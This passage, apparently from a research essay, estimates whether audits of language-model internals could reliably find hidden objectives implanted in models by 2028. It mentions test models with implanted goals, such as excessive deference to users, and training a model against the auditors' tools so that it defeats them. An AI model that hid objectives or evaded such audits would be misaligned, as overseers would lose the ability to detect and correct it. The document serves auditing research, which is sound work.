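Success at the first step is evidence that the problem is tractable, so the chance of success at the second step rises to 68%, and further successes raise it to 76% and then 79% for the steps that follow. A forecaster who gave the audit a probability of 0.6 for scale should imagine reading that a method had met the whole standard on a 2026 model, and ask whether 0.6 still seems right. People find this difficult because they have to imagine being surprised and then work out what else they were wrong about.

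The final probability also depends on the number of steps. Someone who is uncomfortable giving any step more than 80% will reach at most 41% with four steps and 11% with ten, whatever the subject.

Guessing the final number directly is no safer. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and don't adjust far enough. Someone who thinks each of four steps has a 60% chance might feel that the whole plan has about a 40% chance, but multiplying gives 13%.

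Working out where the plan would fail helps check the estimates. The middle estimates imply a 50% chance that no method works on the models of 2026, a 20% chance that the first obstacle is scale, a 15% chance that it is changes in the models, and about a 5% chance that everything else works but time runs out. Anyone who thinks time is the main problem would find that last number much too low and would need to revise the estimates.

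### How one result would move the estimate

Suppose that in early 2027 an outside group announces a small trial on a current model, and an audit that uses internals meets the standard. If some method really can meet it, the chance of passing such a trial might be 80%, since a good method can be unlucky. If none can, the chance might be 10%, because the objectives could happen to be easy ones. By Bayes' rule, the first estimate rises from 0.5 to

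(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

and the product of all four rises from 0.11 to 0.19. If the audit fails the trial, the first estimate falls to 0.18 and the product to 0.04.

We can also use the same result to update the combined estimate of 10%. The chance of a pass is 0.8 if the final answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", the chance is still about 0.41, because in 44% of those cases a method works on present models but something goes wrong later. The odds therefore rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 0.8/0.41 ≈ 0.22, a probability of about 18%.

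Even certainty about the first step would only double the product, to 0.21, because the other three estimates would still apply. A headline about the trial would therefore probably overstate its importance. The calculation also assumes that a failure would have become public. If the group would not have reported a failure, a long silence after the announcement should lower the estimate.

### Acting on a one-in-ten chance

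A developer that plans to rely on such an audit in 2028 also needs a plan for the 90% chance that the audit won't meet the standard. The research may still be worth funding, because a technique can be useful even if it falls far short of the standard.

Suppose a black-box audit finds 70 of 100 implanted objectives. One new technique finds 75, but 68 of those were already found by the audit, so using both finds 77. Another technique finds only 40, but 20 of them are new, so using it with the audit finds 90. The second technique finds fewer objectives on its own but is much more useful alongside the audit, provided that its false alarms are manageable.

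When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated black-box testing tool, the investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It recognized the model that defers too much to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But its successes with a model preoccupied with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, partly because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own. Auditors might therefore do better to run the investigator and Petri separately and then pool the findings.

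Developers should also decide in advance what would justify relying on an audit. Amodei expects formal tests to be a key part of how developers test and deploy their most capable models. A developer could commit to counting a clean result in a safety case only if the same audit had recently found at least 90% of the objectives that outsiders implanted in the model. The 90% should apply to each training method separately, since a good average can hide a method that defeats the auditors. The result would stop counting if the architecture changed or anyone trained the model against the auditors' tools. A developer that sets the threshold only after seeing a score of 84%, with a release date approaching, may decide that 84% is enough.

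Even a "yes" in 2028 would leave a large doubt about whether the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without being a true account of what the activation does. Auditors can check a description against the right answer when the objective was implanted, but they have no such answer when it arose by itself. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat the absence of a damning description as proof of innocence, so a developer's commitment should rule that out too.

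Finally, the estimates help to decide which test to pay for. Suppose a trial of any one step would be as accurate as the one described above. Starting from 0.11, the product of the four estimates would become:

| Step tested | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success on today's models | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Larger models | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| New training and architecture | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.05 |

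The estimate would change most if researchers tested whether the method works on today's models and how future changes in training and architecture would affect it. They could run the first test now, starting with the models and code that Sheshadri and colleagues released. They would need to add clean copies of the models, allow one guess instead of ten, use a stronger investigator, and give a black-box team the same budget. They can test the effect of future changes only partly, for example by comparing looped models with ordinary ones. A failure would be nearly as useful as a success, because a funder could then move money from scaling up the method to safeguards that don't depend on it.
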